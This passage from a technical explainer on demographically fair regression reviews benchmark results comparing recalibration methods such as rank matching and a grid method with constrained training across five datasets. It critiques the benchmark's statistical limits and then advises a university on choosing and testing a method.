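- US crime: 1,994 communities, with the rate of violent crime scaled to 0–1 as the outcome. The authors divided the communities by their share of Black residents, into 970 with an average rate of 0.35 and 1,024 with an average of 0.13.
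- Law school: 20,649 students, with grades scaled to 0–1 and the groups white and non-white.
- Youth survey: a US government survey of young people, set up to imitate a company that hires without seeing applicants' grades. The model predicts the grades, and race defines the groups.
- Portuguese pupils: 649 pupils at two secondary schools, with the final grade as the outcome and gender as the sensitive attribute.
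- Genoa: the 5,000 university students of the running example.

Chzhen and colleagues randomly split each dataset 30 times into 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing, and averaged the results. They chose each method's settings by the two-step rule described earlier for L, which uses the error first and then the KS distance. The table gives the mean squared error and then the KS distance for random forests.

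| Dataset | No constraint | Agarwal and colleagues | Grid method | Rank matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crime | 0.020 / 0.45 | 0.029 / 0.13 | 0.031 / 0.09 | 0.033 / 0.08 |
| Law school | 0.046 / 0.11 | 0.050 / 0.04 | 0.061 / 0.03 | 0.064 / 0.02 |
| Youth survey | 0.055 / 0.55 | 0.065 / 0.07 | 0.064 / 0.05 | 0.070 / 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils | 3.59 / 0.45 | 3.87 / 0.07 | 3.93 / 0.05 | 4.18 / 0.02 |
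| Genoa | 1.31 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.02 | 1.41 / 0.02 | 1.49 / 0.01 |

The KS distance falls and the error mostly rises from left to right. A recalibrated forest beats the method of Agarwal and colleagues on both measures only on the youth survey. In the rank-matching paper, Chzhen and colleagues found that rank matching had about 12 per cent more error and 53 per cent less disparity than that method on average. The disparity figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 on the Genoa data counts as a 50 per cent improvement.

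On the crime data, the errors are close to the minimum that parity requires. The groups' average crime rates differ by 0.22, so parity adds at least 0.25 × 0.22² = 0.012 to the error of a forest whose predictions are right on average. The forest's error is 0.020 without parity, so it would be at least 0.032 with parity. Rank matching has an error of 0.033. The other two methods have errors slightly below 0.032 but leave more disparity.

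On the law school data, recalibration adds far more error than parity should require. Grades between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so the forest's predictions have a variance of at most about 0.2. If the predictions are bell-shaped with the same spread in both groups, a KS distance of 0.11 corresponds to a gap of 0.28 standard deviations between the group means. Parity then adds at most 0.25 × 0.28² × 0.2, or about 0.004. The method of Agarwal and colleagues added about that much, while the two recalibration methods added 0.015 and 0.018. This is the benchmark's clearest evidence against recalibration as the authors ran it, and the papers don't discuss it.

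### Linear models, where the grid method lost

Linear models show a less consistent pattern. The table covers two of the datasets, again with error first and KS second.

| Method | US crime | Youth survey |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.033 / 0.55 | 0.153 / 0.73 |
| Berk and colleagues | 0.037 / 0.16 | 0.189 / 0.49 |
| Oneto and colleagues | 0.037 / 0.14 | 0.156 / 0.50 |
| Grid method | 0.035 / 0.22 | 0.177 / 0.16 |
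| Rank matching | 0.041 / 0.12 | 0.203 / 0.09 |

On the crime data, the grid method left a KS distance of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for Oneto and colleagues' method, although the grid method's error was slightly lower. In theory, recalibration removes disparity equally well whatever the base model. Rank matching reached 0.12 from the same kind of linear model, so the choice of model doesn't explain the grid method's larger disparity. One possible cause is the smoothing in the grid method's search, because both values of β tried are large for outcomes scaled to 0–1, but nobody has tested this.

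On the youth survey, the two methods that train under a constraint left KS distances of about 0.5 with linear models. Both methods penalise or constrain gaps between people with similar outcomes, and a linear model can meet those conditions while the groups' overall prediction distributions stay far apart. With a kernel model, the method of Oneto and colleagues reached 0.06 on the same data.

### How far to trust the benchmark

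The two papers don't provide independent evidence. Their results for the rival methods are identical, down to the standard deviations, so they report one experiment, to which each paper adds a different method of its own. The researchers who developed the recalibration methods also ran the rival methods, using a prototype that Agarwal and colleagues had shared. Outsiders can't check the Genoa column because the data are proprietary.

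The experiments used the same sample for both fitting and recalibration. This made the comparison fair in one respect, because recalibration got no extra data, but the experiments didn't test the procedure that the theorems cover.

It is also unclear how strictly the competing methods were constrained to be fair. In the published NeurIPS reviews, a referee asked how the authors had set the slack for methods such as that of Agarwal and colleagues, and pointed out that the comparison is hard to interpret without a common slack. The published paper lists the settings for the trees, the regularisation, L and β, but not the slack. The same referee suggested adding the post-processing method from *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, which maps each group's outputs to the distribution of the recorded outcomes. The published comparison doesn't include it. The method is simple, but it loses accuracy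 even when the groups don't differ, because predictions vary less than outcomes. If η has a standard deviation of 2 marks and the marks themselves 2.5, stretching the predictions to match adds 0.5² = 0.25 squared marks to the mean squared error.

Another referee asked for full curves of accuracy against fairness, because the best balance depends on the application. One point per method can't show whether a rival is worse or only strikes a different balance. A rough calculation suggests that the rival in the crime data only strikes a different balance. Moving the uncorrected forest's predictions a fraction r of the way to the rank-matched ones adds about r² × 0.013 to the error. Matching the error of Agarwal and colleagues' method, 0.029, takes r = 0.83, which leaves 17 per cent of the gap at each rank. For bell-shaped predictions, the KS distance would then fall from 0.45 to about 0.08. With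 about 300 test communities per group, the measured value would average between 0.08 and 0.15. Agarwal and colleagues' method had a KS distance of 0.13, which is inside that range, so the crime data don't show that either approach is fairer at equal error.

### A KS distance below the sampling noise

For the Portuguese pupils, the method of Agarwal and colleagues has a KS distance of 0.07. Like the distances already noted for the two recalibration methods, this is below the noise floor. The floor is 0.125 if the test pupils are half girls and half boys, and higher for any other split.

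Chance does not explain the KS distance of 0.02 for rank matching, which Chzhen and colleagues report as the average over 30 test sets. If we sort the forecasts for 97 girls and 97 boys from lowest to highest and keep a running count of each group, a KS distance of about 0.02 means that the two counts never differ by more than two. If the forecasts carry no information about gender and no two are equal, every order of the pupils is equally likely, and the counts stay that close in about one test set in a hundred billion. The column therefore can't show which method is fairer.

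The standard deviations don't help to judge the differences either. They are about a tenth of the average, for both error and KS distance, in nearly every cell where rounding doesn't hide the ratio. Sampling noise in a KS distance depends mainly on the size of the test groups, so it should not shrink in proportion to the distance.

The experiments support only modest conclusions. Recalibration greatly reduced large disparities, such as those in the crime data and the youth survey. On the crime data, the loss in accuracy was close to the smallest possible for that reduction. The benchmark doesn't show that recalibration beats a well-tuned method that trains under the constraint.

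### Newer comparisons

There have been few direct comparisons since then. In the main one, on group-blind prediction, Chzhen and colleagues (2024) found their algorithm competitive with or better than that of Agarwal and colleagues. They fixed one weakness of the earlier benchmark by running both methods at five levels of slack, from 1/2 down to 1/65,536, and plotting the results. But each test set has about 400 records, for which the noise floor is at least 0.087. The two smallest slacks, 0.004 and 0.00002, are far below what such a test can detect, so the left-hand ends of the curves give little evidence about which method is fairer.

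Other recent papers compare recalibration methods with each other or with no correction. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* tested its method on quantile regression with the crime data, using four racial groups and 100 random splits. It compared the method with an earlier correction by Liu and colleagues, which finds the fair function closest to an ordinary quantile model. The newer method had a lower quantile loss and kept the KS distance low. It minimises that loss directly and estimates one function of rank from everyone's data, whereas the older method estimates one per group, and those estimates are unstable when a group is small.

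In that experiment, the authors first kept the settings with the lowest 10 per cent of KS distances and then took the one with the lowest loss, reversing the order of the 2020 rule. Either order is defensible, but the two orders put a method at different points on its trade-off curve, so KS values from the two papers aren't comparable even though both use the crime data. The authors also fitted and recalibrated on the same sample.

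Charpentier and colleagues tested no method that trains under the fairness constraint. Xian and colleagues did not compare their private method with any others because they knew of no other private method. They referred readers to the 2020 rank-matching paper for comparisons with in-processing, so the field still relies on the 2020 benchmark for those comparisons.

Studies comparing fairness methods are much larger for classification than for regression. Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* covered more than 11,000 models and favoured post-processing. It identified two errors in earlier comparisons: methods started from different base models, and they relaxed the fairness constraint to different degrees. The second error also affects the 2020 regression benchmark.

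*ABCFair* (2024), another classification benchmark, shows how much the choice of scoring can affect results. Error Parity, the software from Cruz and Hardt's study, performed very well when the benchmark scored its decisions, as intended. It performed much worse when the benchmark scored probabilities, as did the 2018 reduction of Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, because neither method optimises for probabilities. A regression benchmark could go wrong in a similar way if it scored the grid method's rounded forecasts for an application that needs continuous ones.

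### Software

Public code exists for the grid method, the 2024 group-blind algorithm and the private method of Xian and colleagues. All three are research code accompanying a paper, not maintained libraries.

In 2024, Chzhen and colleagues found few open-source alternatives for group-blind regression under demographic parity. Fairlearn, a popular Python package for fair machine learning, didn't support this constraint for regression at the time, so they obtained code directly from Agarwal and colleagues. Running it for the comparison on the crime and law school data took 13.5 hours on a laptop. Fairlearn may have added support since then, so it's worth checking the current release before training under the constraint.

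Rank matching hardly needs a library, because a programmer can write the sort, the search in a sorted list and the weighted average in a few dozen lines. The university should test this code on artificial data with a known gap, such as the two uniform groups from the earlier example, before using it on students.

### Choosing a method

Recalibration is the natural choice when the university can't retrain the model, for example because it bought the model from a vendor. It needs only the model's outputs and each student's group, so the vendor doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

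If the university can change the model, it should work on accuracy first. Fukuchi concludes from the theory that practitioners can concentrate on ordinary regression and adapt the result, and the benchmark supports this. On all five datasets, the forest corrected by the grid method had both a lower error and a lower KS distance than the uncorrected linear model. But on the law school data, a kernel model corrected by the grid method did better than the corrected forest, with an error of 0.050 and a KS distance of 0.02, compared with 0.061 and 0.03. Recalibrating two or three good models and comparing the results is therefore worthwhile.

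**Unlabelled data.** Rank matching leaves an average KS distance of about 1.74/√N for groups of N people each, so a typical distance of 0.05 takes roughly 1,200 unlabelled people per group, and 0.1 takes roughly 300. Looking up ranks in the whole sample halves the number of people needed. Most universities can get this many from a single intake.

When unlabelled data are scarce, the university has to take records for the correction from the training set or reuse them. With a few thousand graded students, it can set some aside. With a few hundred, doing so makes the base model less accurate and still leaves the correction noisy. Training under the constraint doesn't avoid the problem, since its fairness guarantee also depends on the number of people in each group. With so few students, cross-fitting or removing only part of the disparity is more sensible than aiming for exact parity, which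 the university couldn't confirm with a test.

**Group unknown at prediction.** The 2024 algorithm is the first choice if the university has plenty of unlabelled students and a reliable model of gender given the features. If the university doesn't trust that model, the method of Agarwal and colleagues is safer, because it uses recorded gender in training and never has to estimate it. Both require a test sample with recorded gender.

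**Restricted models.** A university that must use a simple model can often fit one for each group and match ranks afterwards, but the corrected forecast is no longer a simple formula. If the university has to publish a linear score, it should train under the constraint, as Oneto and colleagues do, then check the whole distribution, because substantial disparity can remain, as in the youth survey. It should do the same if its simple model may not use gender at all.

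**Continuous or discrete forecasts.** Rank matching suits forecasts that people will sort or compare closely, since the grid method creates many ties. The grid method suits outcomes with natural steps, such as half marks or salary bands. It is also better when the forecasts should be fair for any use, not only cut-offs, because its guarantee covers the TV distance. It doesn't require the university to keep a list of other students' predictions. The method in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* suits medians, quantiles or counts better and can fit either a step function or a smooth curve, but its second step needs recorded outcomes.

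The simplest way to remove part of the disparity is to average the base model's forecast with the rank-matched one. This controls the gap in marks, but it controls the KS distance only indirectly. If a rule sets a limit α on the KS distance, the linear program of Xian and colleagues enforces it directly by keeping each group's distribution within α/2 of a common one, so no two groups differ by more than α. A university that doesn't need privacy can leave out the noise that provides it. The program works on bins, so its forecasts are discrete and partly random.
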